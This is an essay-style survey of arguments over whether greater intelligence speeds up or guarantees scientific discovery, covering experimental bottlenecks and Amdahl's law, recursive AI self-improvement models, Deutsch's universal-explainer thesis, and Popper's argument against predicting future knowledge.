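Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, turns the need for data into a formal argument. He treats an intelligent system as a predictor that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and lists four ways it could get better at predicting:

- **Accuracy:** it could calculate its updates more exactly, but never better than perfectly.
- **Speed:** it could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
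- **Prior:** it could start with better beliefs, but Benthall thinks that having the right ones is a matter of luck rather than intelligence.
- **Data:** it could get more informative data, but only by interacting with the world.

Suppose a perfect reasoner wants to know whether a drug cures 50% or 60% of patients. It considers both equally likely at first, and its only evidence is how many patients recover. After ten patients, it will pick the right answer about 63% of the time. This rises to 84% after 100 patients and 99.9% after 1,000. Thinking a million times faster would not improve its accuracy after ten patients.

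But a more intelligent researcher might understand how the drug works and measure the right chemical in each patient's blood, rather than only counting recoveries. Ten patients might then be enough.

Benthall describes his paper in its subtitle as a refutation of Bostrom, but he concedes that his argument is not decisive. Commenters in a forum discussion of the paper replied that self-improvement may have a limit far above the human level. One argued that much of intelligence consists of finding good approximations when data and memory are scarce, which leaves a lot of room to improve before reaching perfect calculation. The commenter added that an AI with internet access would already have far more data than it could process in a reasonable time.

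### Better experiments instead of fewer thoughts

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares accept that experiments take time, but argue that better minds would need fewer of them and would run them faster. They make this case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A better mind might realise that old data already contained the answer. It might think of a quicker test, or run several tests at once and separate the results afterwards. It might engineer a single bacterium to make every drug it wanted to try, instead of ordering them from a laboratory one by one.

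Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity as their example of old data. During an eclipse in May 1919, astronomers confirmed that the Sun bends starlight, but the theory had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't. They therefore argue that waiting for the eclipse didn't delay any real progress. (They put the wait at eight years, but Einstein completed the theory in November 1915.) Thought did make the experiment less urgent in this case, but someone still had to spend years observing Mercury.

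Better minds might also run many unreliable tests in parallel. Suppose a careful test takes a month, while a quick one takes a day and is right 80% of the time. A researcher who runs 21 quick tests at once and takes the majority result will be right 99.9% of the time if the errors are independent. But if all 21 tests use mouse cells, and mouse cells react differently from human ones, all 21 may be wrong. A smart enough researcher might suspect this, but she would have to test human cells to find out.

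The website also cites the Human Genome Project. The organisers expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. That isn't a dramatic acceleration. More impressively, researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using better methods and equipment. This suggests that a bottleneck that looks fixed at the start of a project may not stay fixed.

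### Amdahl's law

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the remaining limit with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel by horse. A car ten times faster cuts the travel to 0.2 hours, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour. The whole trip takes 1.2 hours, which is only 2.5 times faster.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of a task becomes s times faster, then

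overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For the shopping trip, p is 2/3 and s is 10, so the speed-up is 2.5. As s grows, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 3 in this case, because the hour in the shop remains however fast the car is.

The same formula applies to the two groups studying the resistant bacterium. Suppose each round of research takes an ordinary group ten weeks, with four weeks of planning and analysis and six weeks of waiting for cultures to grow.

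| Change | Length of a round | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking is 10 times faster | 6.4 weeks | 1.6 |
| Thinking is 1,000 times faster | 6.004 weeks | 1.7 |
| Thinking is 1,000 times faster and experiments take half as long | 3.004 weeks | 3.3 |
| Thinking is 1,000 times faster and experiments take a tenth as long | 0.604 weeks | 16.6 |

Once thinking takes almost no time, nearly all further gains have to come from the experiments. This supports Kelly's position if smarter minds can't do much about slow experiments, and Yudkowsky and Soares's position if smarter minds can.

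The time spent waiting for experiments also affects which group is likely to win. Suppose each round of experiments has the same small chance of success for both groups. A group that thinks a thousand times faster but waits just as long for its cultures will complete about 1.7 rounds for every one its rival completes, giving it about a 62% chance of finding the answer first. To raise that chance above 90%, it would have to choose better experiments or make them quicker.

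### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tried to list the bottlenecks in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much extra output a farm would get from one more worker or one more field. Amodei thinks we should ask the same about intelligence, and work out which other inputs hold progress back when intelligence is plentiful. An air force that has run out of planes gets little benefit from hiring more pilots. He names five limiting factors:

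- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and people all take time to do things.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists, for instance, can't choose between some theories without new measurements.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that better reasoning adds little. If errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend it by only about ten days.
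- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits can all delay a technology.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, however intelligent it is.

Amodei expects most of these limits, except physical laws, to loosen as intelligent systems find ways around them, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. He guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

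By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to eliminate or shorten nearly all of the waiting in biology. That may be possible for laboratory work, but it seems less likely for a trial that has to show whether a drug prevents dementia twenty years later. The tenfold forecast also comes from the head of a company that sells AI, who has an interest in people believing it.

### Harder discoveries and more researchers

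Even if experiments were fast, discoveries might keep getting harder, as Thorstad argues. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some result, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, by the research effort behind it. The fall in semiconductor research productivity that Thorstad cites comes from this paper. For the United States economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so research effort has to double that often to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

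Suppose machines multiplied research effort tenfold overnight, and it then stayed at that level. If progress is proportional to effort, it would at first be ten times as fast, but discoveries would also become harder ten times as fast. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, progress would fall back to its original pace after about 17 years. In that time, it would have produced about 43 years' worth of advances at the original pace.

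These figures measure the amount of research effort, not the researchers' intelligence. A group of much better researchers may achieve more than a group twice the size with the usual ability. The figures also don't show why productivity fell. Researchers may have used up the easy ideas, or they may now spend more of their time on grant applications.

More importantly, effort might keep growing beyond the new level without more people, as it would in an intelligence explosion like Good's.

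### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out how strong this feedback has to be. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress in AI that keeps speeding up without more human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. In the version of their model that they fit to data, it happens if

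(return to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both seem to triple every year, which puts the return at 1. The third factor is estimated at about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. This means that doubling an algorithm's efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

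Nobody has measured the second factor well, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would have to be to sustain an acceleration. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that using Claude made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, which is below the required 15%, and the researchers think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

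This is weaker evidence against an acceleration than it seems, because 9% is an average. If the last eight of the 16 points had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. The threshold is uncertain too. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. Faster growth in research effort would raise it. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

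Bottlenecks could still stop AI from rapidly improving itself. AI research doesn't have to wait for cells to grow, but it depends heavily on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, while experiments used the other 90%. They also describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until a part it can't improve limits further progress. If a piece of software already runs at half of its maximum possible efficiency, no amount of intelligence can more than double that efficiency. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts less formally that adding more agents and computing power will bring more repetition and waste, so that progress looks closer to linear than exponential.

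An acceleration in AI might not spread to the rest of science. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is most likely in work where a computer can check the results quickly, such as software and mathematics. An AI that became twice as good each month at improving its own training could still have to wait six weeks for a laboratory culture to grow.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which higher initial research productivity speeds up progress but doesn't make it self-amplifying. A smarter group could therefore discover things much sooner than its rival even if those discoveries never made the group any smarter.

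### Slower is not the same as contingent

Slow experiments, scarce data and rising difficulty all limit how much faster a more intelligent group can make progress, but they don't show that its progress is contingent. If both groups studying the bacterium have to wait six weeks for every culture, the wait delays the explanation of its resistance but doesn't change what the explanation is.

Bottlenecks can make early choices matter more, though. A group that can run only one large experiment this decade may spend ten years on the wrong one. But a critic who calls its progress contingent would still have to show that the group could easily have chosen differently, and that a different choice would have led to a different outcome.

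## The argument that discovery depends on ideas, not brainpower

Deutsch agrees that experiments would slow down even a very fast machine. But his main argument would still apply if every experiment took a second, because a researcher has to think of something to test, and he holds that no amount of computing power ensures that anyone will. He makes the case in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in later essays and interviews. It runs roughly as follows:

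1. Brains are universal computers, so they can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. Two minds can therefore differ in their hardware only in speed and memory, and technology can add both to any mind.
3. People can in principle understand whatever any mind can understand.
4. What decides which problems a mind solves is its knowledge.
5. New knowledge comes from conjecture and criticism, and nobody can say beforehand which conjectures a problem will need.
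6. So more computing power alone doesn't guarantee any discovery.

### Universal computers and universal explainers

Even a simple computer can be universal. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a 2023 podcast, Deutsch says that even the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. Pinker replies that he wouldn't advise anyone to play video games on it. Both are right, because universality concerns which programs a computer can run given enough time and memory, not how well it runs them.

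Deutsch thinks the same is true of brains. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he writes that people can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can, limited only by speed and memory. He even believes an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could rewire its neurons in the right way. On this view, the chimpanzee Gua never learned to speak because her brain lacked the right program, not because it was too small.

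Deutsch needs another argument for his claim that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained, because running a program isn't the same as understanding something. He gives one in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in reply to the astronomer Martin Rees (quoted in the forum thread *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*). Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if the only problem is that our brains are too slow or too small, we can use computers, as we have long used pencil and paper. If the obstacle is something else, he argues, Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

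There might be natural explanations that other minds could understand and ours can't, just as chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory. David Deutsch would say that people, unlike chimpanzees, can create explanations, and that this ability has no upper limit. He may be right, but nobody has proved it the way Alan Turing proved that universal computers are possible.

One commenter in the thread says that with an endless notebook and unlimited time he could probably calculate A(5, 5), a value of the fast-growing Ackermann function (even A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits), but that this would have little to do with understanding the result. Another points out that he could have learned the rules of logic in kindergarten without having any idea what they were for. He accepts that he might come to understand anything if someone slowly added better hardware to his brain, but says he still couldn't go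 back and explain it to his present self. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that radically augmenting people would create a different kind of intelligence, so it wouldn't show what people can understand as they are.

If Deutsch is right about universal explainers, a less intelligent group could eventually make any discovery that a smarter group could, but his claim doesn't settle which group would make it first.

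### Time, memory and the travelling salesman

Deutsch admits that some computations would take longer than the age of the universe. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 trips, so a computer that checks a billion a second needs about two years to try them all. A computer a million times faster could try every trip for only 24 cities in the same time.

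This is a problem for anyone who assumes that people can do in practice whatever they can do in principle, because a drug that would take a chemist ten thousand years to design can't help today's patients. In the same forum thread, a critic of Deutsch argues that limits of quantity become limits of quality, because a mind with finite memory can't hold every theory.

The example also partly supports Deutsch, though. In 1954 the mathematicians George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found the shortest route through 49 American cities, working largely by hand. Their method ruled out almost all the routes without checking them individually. Checking every route at a billion a second would have taken about 10^44 years, so a good idea helped far more than a computer's speed could have.

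Deutsch argues that technology can equalise differences in speed and memory, because people can use whatever hardware the machines use. This may be true in the long run, but it doesn't help a group that is behind today. If one group gets a thousandfold increase in speed in January and its rival gets the same increase in December, the first group will have had almost a thousand years of extra thinking time. A human rival also has to find a way to speed up human thought, which is much harder than buying a faster computer. So even if the hardware of minds differs only in speed and memory, those differences can easily decide who makes a discovery first.

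### Patel's literacy and twin evidence

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued against Deutsch's view in a January 2022 essay. According to its summary, Patel thinks the universal explainers hypothesis can't explain "why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". He raised several of his objections with Deutsch in an interview, *David Deutsch*.

Patel started with a survey of American adults. By his account, 21 to 24% were in the lowest band for literacy and couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have invented quantum computing.

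Deutsch replied that if the problem affects 24% of the population, it must be in their software, meaning the ideas and skills they have acquired, not their hardware. He compared them to his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

The survey is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. According to the official 1993 report by Irwin Kirsch and colleagues, about a quarter of the people in the lowest band were immigrants who may have been just learning English, and many people in that band could total a deposit slip. But Deutsch's reply is also weak, because common problems can have physical causes. For example, about a third of the world's people are short-sighted because of the shape of their eyes.

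Patel's second piece of evidence, which is harder to dismiss, came from identical twins raised in different families. He said that their IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8, nearly as high as the correlation between one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unmeasured trait, perhaps in their appearance, that leads both sets of parents to treat them similarly. Patel objected that parents in different homes would all have to respond to a trait that no researcher has identified.

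The psychologist Nancy Segal has tested a similar explanation for why twins have similar personalities. She gave questionnaires to pairs of unrelated look-alikes and found that their personalities were hardly more similar than those of strangers. Her result makes Deutsch's suggestion less likely, though she didn't test intelligence. Pinker adds that researchers can compare adopted siblings with biological ones, or look directly at people's genes.

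So genes probably account for much of the difference in test scores. That doesn't refute universality, because genes could make one universal brain faster than another. Deutsch also accepts that some of the brain's software may be inborn. No twin study measures what a person could understand with unlimited time and the right teaching.

The evidence does count against a stronger claim that people sometimes attribute to Deutsch, that universality makes everyone equally intelligent. *Universality and IQ*, a podcast episode about the dispute, describes Hall as arguing for this claim and discusses whether Deutsch's admirers state his view accurately. In the interview with Patel, Deutsch claims only that all people and AGIs have the same range. Two people with the same range can still solve problems at very different speeds, and a race between research groups depends on that difference, whether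 it comes from hardware, software or upbringing.

### The uranium example

The second half of Deutsch's argument is that a universal computer doesn't come with the necessary knowledge built in. It can run a program that cures a disease, but somebody has to know enough to write that program.

Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that all new knowledge begins as a guess. Scientists conjecture an explanation, then look for mistakes in it through argument and experiment. Data alone can't supply the guess, and Deutsch says that Bayesian updating can at best choose among existing guesses.

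Pinker asked why people couldn't build a creative machine and still restrict what it cared about. Deutsch replied that nobody can tell in advance what kind of knowledge a problem will require. He gave the example of someone in 1900 asking how to produce as much electricity as people would want in 2000. An inventor might have looked into better steam engines, electrochemistry or solar energy, but nobody would have said that the answer lay in the properties of the uranium atom.

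Deutsch notes that 1900 is a convenient year because radioactivity had just been discovered. Physicists therefore knew that some atoms released energy, but they had no reason to connect this with power stations. A thinking machine of that time with no way to consider uranium could not have come up with nuclear power. It could have kept improving steam engines for a while, but Deutsch says it would eventually have run into "a brick wall". He thinks the same would happen with any other route to a solution, because each would eventually require an idea that was not on whatever list people had drawn up in 1900.

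Even a machine that could think of using uranium for energy would have needed several other ideas. Physicists did not discover the neutron until 1932, and the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in 1938 that neutrons could split uranium. A nuclear reactor first generated electricity in 1951.

Deutsch's example is a little too simple as a claim about electricity, because nuclear power supplied only about a sixth of the world's electricity in 2000, and a machine with no concept of uranium could have found other ways to generate it. A bigger weakness is that Deutsch builds the blind spot into his machine. His example shows that a blind spot can prevent a discovery however fast the machine thinks, but not that an unrestricted superintelligence would have one.

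Deutsch's best answer is that nobody could check whether the machine can consider every important idea. An engineer in 1900, for example, wouldn't have known to test it on neutrons. This is a good reason to doubt any guarantee, but we can't infer from it how often a very intelligent machine would miss something important.

This argument is compatible with deterministic progress. Deutsch allows that an AGI could be a deterministic program, and says only that without running it, nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think. That makes its discoveries unpredictable, as Popper also concluded in a well-known proof about the growth of knowledge.

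### Modern brains without progress

Deutsch also argues from history. He says people had the mental ability to make progress for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost none, and improvements came so slowly that a typical person never saw one. If creative brains were enough, rapid progress should have begun as soon as they existed.

He thinks people were using their creativity to copy each other. Copying a complicated skill takes some imagination, because a child who watches an adult light a fire has to guess what each step is for. Cutting a groove in wood makes no sense until the child realises the groove will hold the kindling. Brains that were good at such guesses spread because they preserved useful skills, even though hardly anyone used this ability to invent anything.

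Deutsch explains the lack of invention by the way ideas spread. An idea that people copy faithfully tends to outlast one that they keep changing. Customs that discouraged change therefore had an advantage, and children grew up in what he calls a static culture, where punishments and rewards left them unable to imagine doing things differently. Societies escaped through what Popper called a "tradition of criticism", in which each generation teaches the next to question inherited ideas. Deutsch dates its lasting success to the Enlightenment, though he gives ancient Athens as an earlier case of unusual progress.

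There is little direct evidence for this account. Nobody knows how parents treated children 100,000 years ago, and anthropologists have found that many recent hunter-gatherer societies are fairly indulgent towards children. Small populations, the lack of writing and the unstable climate of the last ice age could also have slowed progress. The earlier example of a group that passes on 90% of its skills suggests almost the opposite explanation, that skills stop accumulating because people copy them too badly rather than too well.

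These explanations agree that modern brains weren't sufficient, and this is all that Deutsch needs for his conclusion.

Deutsch tells a similar story about his own field, quantum computing. Physicists had quantum theory and mathematicians had a theory of computation by the late 1930s, but nobody thought of combining them into a quantum computer until the 1980s. Deutsch blames a scientific culture that rewarded small steps, and mathematicians who treated computation as abstract and unrelated to physics. He helped found the field, so he isn't neutral. It may also be that few people saw a use for quantum computers until they had tried to simulate quantum physics on ordinary ones.

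A society of very intelligent machines could get stuck for the same reasons. Suppose ten thousand machine scientists learn from each other's papers, and each gets more computing time when the others approve of its work. They might soon agree on one way of explaining antibiotic resistance and leave every alternative without computing time. More intelligence could make this worse if it made the machines better at predicting what the others would approve of. Deutsch warns that if people tried to evolve AGIs in a simulated world, they wouldn't know how to prevent "the evolution of a static culture".

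This is only a possibility. Machines could start with everything humans have written about criticism, including the work of Popper and Deutsch, which prehistoric people did not have. They might also admit mistakes more easily than humans do, since they needn't have careers to protect. But whether they would depends on how people build and organise them, not only on how intelligent they are.

### Whether a smarter mind makes better guesses

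Deutsch's critics can accept that discovery needs conjecture and criticism and still argue that intelligence is what makes a mind good at both. One commenter in *Creative blocks*, a forum discussion of an essay by Deutsch, argues that creativity must be some form of search, which becomes more efficient with experience.

Better criticism alone could make a large difference. Suppose both groups studying the bacterium have the same hundred possible explanations, one of which is right, and each explanation takes six weeks to test. The ordinary group tests them in random order and needs about 50 tests on average, or almost six years. The smarter group first rules out ninety explanations by careful reasoning, so it needs only five or six tests on average and finishes in about eight months.

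Deutsch accepts that the pursuit of understanding is a search "in the broadest sense", but says it has no fixed target. Chess programs improved because programmers found ways to limit the programs' search to promising moves, which was possible because the goal is always checkmate. In science, researchers change their minds about what they are looking for, so a program that saves time by ignoring whatever seems unpromising may miss something that later proves important, as uranium did.

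In 1934, Enrico Fermi's team in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Most physicists considered this impossible and ignored it, and nobody showed that uranium nuclei split until 1938. Although Fermi was one of the ablest physicists of the century and had the evidence in his own laboratory, he missed the discovery. But Noddack had little theory to support her suggestion and didn't test it, so physicists had good reason to dismiss it, even though she turned out to be right.

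Deutsch could also reply that skill at guessing is a kind of knowledge, which others can learn. He imagines that the tennis player Michael Chang, who was much shorter than most of his rivals, became better than them by putting more thought into his game, though he says he doesn't know whether this is true. A less gifted group might likewise beat a more gifted one by thinking harder about the right problem, although most short people don't become tennis champions.

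The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks Deutsch showed that intelligence makes little difference. If a smarter mind has more good conjectures and discards bad ones sooner, it will usually discover more, and the long-term studies of gifted children suggest that this is true of people. The premise that knowledge decides which problems get solved therefore needs to be qualified, because a mind's ability affects how quickly it gains that knowledge. The conclusion that more computing power guarantees nothing still stands, but it is modest, because someone who expects a superintelligence to win 99 races out of 100 can accept it without changing their plans.

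Deutsch also thinks a missing idea can eventually be found. When Pinker asked whether the atomic bomb was inevitable, Deutsch said that without the war it was very unlikely to have appeared by 1945, but that the secret would probably have got out by 2023 anyway.

### Whether present AI can create explanations

Deutsch also claims that today's AI can't create explanations at all. In an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, he wrote that AGI must be possible because computation is universal, but that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, *Knowledge creation and its risks*, includes the line "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI". After the release of ChatGPT, he told the investor Naval Ravikant in *The Deutsch Files I* that his view had not fundamentally changed.

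In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked David Deutsch about a future model that solves quantum gravity (the problem of reconciling quantum theory with general relativity) and can explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch said this would change his mind because it would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

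Others have a less sweeping version of the same doubt. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes true creativity as forming a new concept rather than just extrapolating from what people already know. Reed Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, reports his proposed test, which is whether an AI could rediscover relativity from only the evidence Einstein had. The article's answer in June 2026 was "probably not".

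The argument about missing ideas does not depend on this claim. Suppose an AI produces a new and correct theory of quantum gravity next year. Deutsch would have been wrong about that kind of machine, but the machine, like a human physicist, could still fail to have a great idea. Its success would show that it was able to think of the answer, not that it was bound to. And even if Deutsch is right that no present AI can create an explanation, discoveries might still be inevitable for any minds that can.

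The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the course of discovery is contingent. He thinks aliens would probably have very different science and technology from ours (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Michael Nielsen*, 2026). If he is right, two civilisations could both be full of brilliant, creative minds and still spend thousands of years discovering different things.

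## Whether future discoveries can be predicted

Deutsch's uranium example is a case of a more general argument that Popper set out in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper's target was "historicism", his name for theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found laws of history and use them to foretell what comes next. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the preface, gives his five steps:

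1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So no theory of history can support predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism fails.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because nobody can know today what people will only know tomorrow. In the essay's example, anyone in 1957 who clearly understood how the internet would work would already have had the knowledge, so it would no longer have been a future discovery.

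*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates step 3 with the economist Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would run out of food. Malthus was wrong because he couldn't know what people would later learn about farming.

Popper admitted that finding step 2 convincing was not the same as proving it. In *The Open Universe* (1982), he presented a separate proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. In a simpler example than his, an engineer programs a machine to forecast at noon whether it will print "yes" or "no" at midnight, and then to print the opposite. The machine's forecast will always be wrong, but an engineer who reads the program and the noon forecast can always predict what the machine will print.

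Popper extended his conclusion to whole societies, arguing that none can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. An outsider might still be able to predict that knowledge. For example, a maths teacher often knows what her pupils will work out for themselves during the school year, because she worked it out years ago. A superintelligence could perhaps predict human discoveries in the same way, though Popper's proof would still apply to its own discoveries.

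### What the argument leaves open

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. Suppose a professor tells her class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. Her reason is true, but it doesn't show that there are any answers the class doesn't know. Similarly, Popper's argument doesn't show that people will ever discover anything new.

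This is right, but it doesn't weaken Popper's argument much, because past discoveries give us plenty of reason to expect surprises, as the article accepts. The article's more important objection is that we may still know some things about the future even if we can't know everything important about it.

The article mentions, without relying on the point, that people foresaw television before they knew how to build one. In 1908 the engineer Alan Campbell Swinton proposed using cathode-ray tubes both to capture pictures and to display them, almost twenty years before anyone demonstrated electronic television. Similarly, in 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that wheat growers would run short of nitrogen fertiliser and said that chemists would have to learn to make it from the air. Fritz Haber showed how in 1909, using high pressure and a catalyst. Crookes was right about the field and the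 purpose, but he expected the method to use electric arcs.

Popper's argument rules out knowing the full content of a discovery beforehand, but it is compatible with reasonable forecasts of the field, the rough date, the rate of progress or who will make the discovery first.

Popper allowed some social predictions. Economists, for example, can predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions, and then test whether they do. The prediction "Given equal resources, the more intelligent of two groups will usually solve a problem first" has the same conditional form, but Popper might not have allowed it because it is about the growth of knowledge.

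### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess shows how such a prediction can be reasonable. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it and told him that nobody could write that story.

Arbital's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict all of Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as it does by making those moves. Most of us can't predict its moves, but we can still predict that it will beat us.

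Suppose you play chess against Deep Blue and, on every turn, estimate the probability that it will choose each legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. On any one turn, your predictions for the two players are identical, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. You also react differently to surprises. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength you missed, so your chances of winning look worse, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

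The analogy is limited because chess has a fixed goal, which Deutsch says science lacks. The rules of chess also determine every legal move, so if a strong program loses, it's unlikely to be because it couldn't consider the right one. Nobody has a comparable list of possible ideas in biology. Followers of Deutsch also object that a chess program only calculates and doesn't create new knowledge.

The researchers who tested mathematically gifted children in the 1970s did not know what any of them would invent, but they could have correctly predicted that the highest scorers would be the most likely to hold patents decades later.

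### How far trends can be trusted

Forecasters also extrapolate trends. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Toni Muendel, who applies Deutsch's ideas to AI, defended the claim that nobody can guess what knowledge people will create. A commenter replied that we can say future computer chips will use energy more efficiently even if we don't know what they will look like. Muendel accepted that such predictions work in small steps if progress continues, but said engineers can't predict the version after the next one.

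People have sometimes predicted a future technology's performance remarkably well, even though they couldn't predict its design. By Thorstad's figures, the number of transistors on the best circuits doubled about 25 times between 1972 and 2022, or once every two years, which is the rate Intel co-founder Gordon Moore forecast in 1975. Engineers kept up that rate through many generations of chips, using methods that nobody had in 1975.

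Other trends have failed. In 1996 Andy Grove, then head of Intel, predicted that by 2011 a chip would have a billion transistors and run at 10 gigahertz. He was right about the transistors, but speeds levelled off at around 4 gigahertz because faster chips overheated. The trend in speed had depended on smaller transistors using proportionally less power, which they stopped doing in the 2000s. As Jordan wrote in *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963), forecasts from trends are unreliable because we rarely know all the conditions a trend depends on, and the further ahead we look, the more likely one of them is to change.

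A new kind of knowledge can also break a trend. Someone in 1935 who extrapolated the power of bombs would have badly underestimated those of 1945, because the Hiroshima bomb was more than a thousand times as powerful as any conventional one.

The website Farnam Street quotes Popper's broader objection to extrapolation. However carefully we watch a single caterpillar, we won't learn that it will become a butterfly. We know that only because people have watched other caterpillars, but there is only one human history to observe.

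In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used the early cost records of 53 technologies to forecast their later costs, then compared those forecasts with the actual costs. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, roughly as their model predicted. Forecasters can therefore use past errors to estimate how wrong a trend is likely to be. They can't do this for machines far more intelligent than people, because nobody has observed such a machine yet.

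In early 2022 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wrote that there was no scientific basis for predicting the pace of progress in AI. Research can stall for decades, as it has on unifying the forces of physics, or advance suddenly, as it did with deep learning. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of a specific year, but a forecaster could still give a wide range of dates.

### Popper's argument and *AI 2027*

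*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and become far more intelligent than people. Brett Hall, who hosts ToKCast, a podcast about Deutsch's ideas, has criticised it at length. In the episode *AI and Philosophy of Science* (2025), he says that Kokotajlo and his colleagues, like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, simply assume that AI will create knowledge by some kind of "Bayesian reasoning". He thinks they misunderstand where new explanations come from.

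A post on the Effective Altruism Forum draws on Hall's critique and adds Popper's argument, claiming that any forecast of the course of science is prophecy, however much mathematics it contains. The post also argues that forecasters who admit they may be wrong about the timeline still assume the outcome is inevitable.

The warning is fair, since a late discovery differs from one that never comes, but the rest is overstated. *AI 2027* mainly forecasts how capable AI will become and how quickly, which doesn't require knowing every idea that would make this happen. The forecast does depend on the missing ideas continuing to arrive at roughly the recent rate. Popper's argument shows that nobody can check this assumption by looking at the ideas themselves, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false.

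Hall would say it is false, because he thinks building a machine that can create explanations requires a breakthrough in philosophy, and better scores on today's tests don't bring that breakthrough any closer. If he is right, the trend is a poor guide. But his claim is about AI and doesn't follow from Popper's argument.

The post also predicts that AI will keep improving without causing long-term unemployment, and that people in the future will be richer and healthier. If nobody can forecast anything that depends on new knowledge, that rules out these predictions too.

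In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario that anticipated the rise of chatbots, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars and American controls on chip exports. So many people make predictions about AI that one person's good record is only weak evidence that their next forecast will be right. But his record does show that some forecasts turn out well even in a field full of new ideas.

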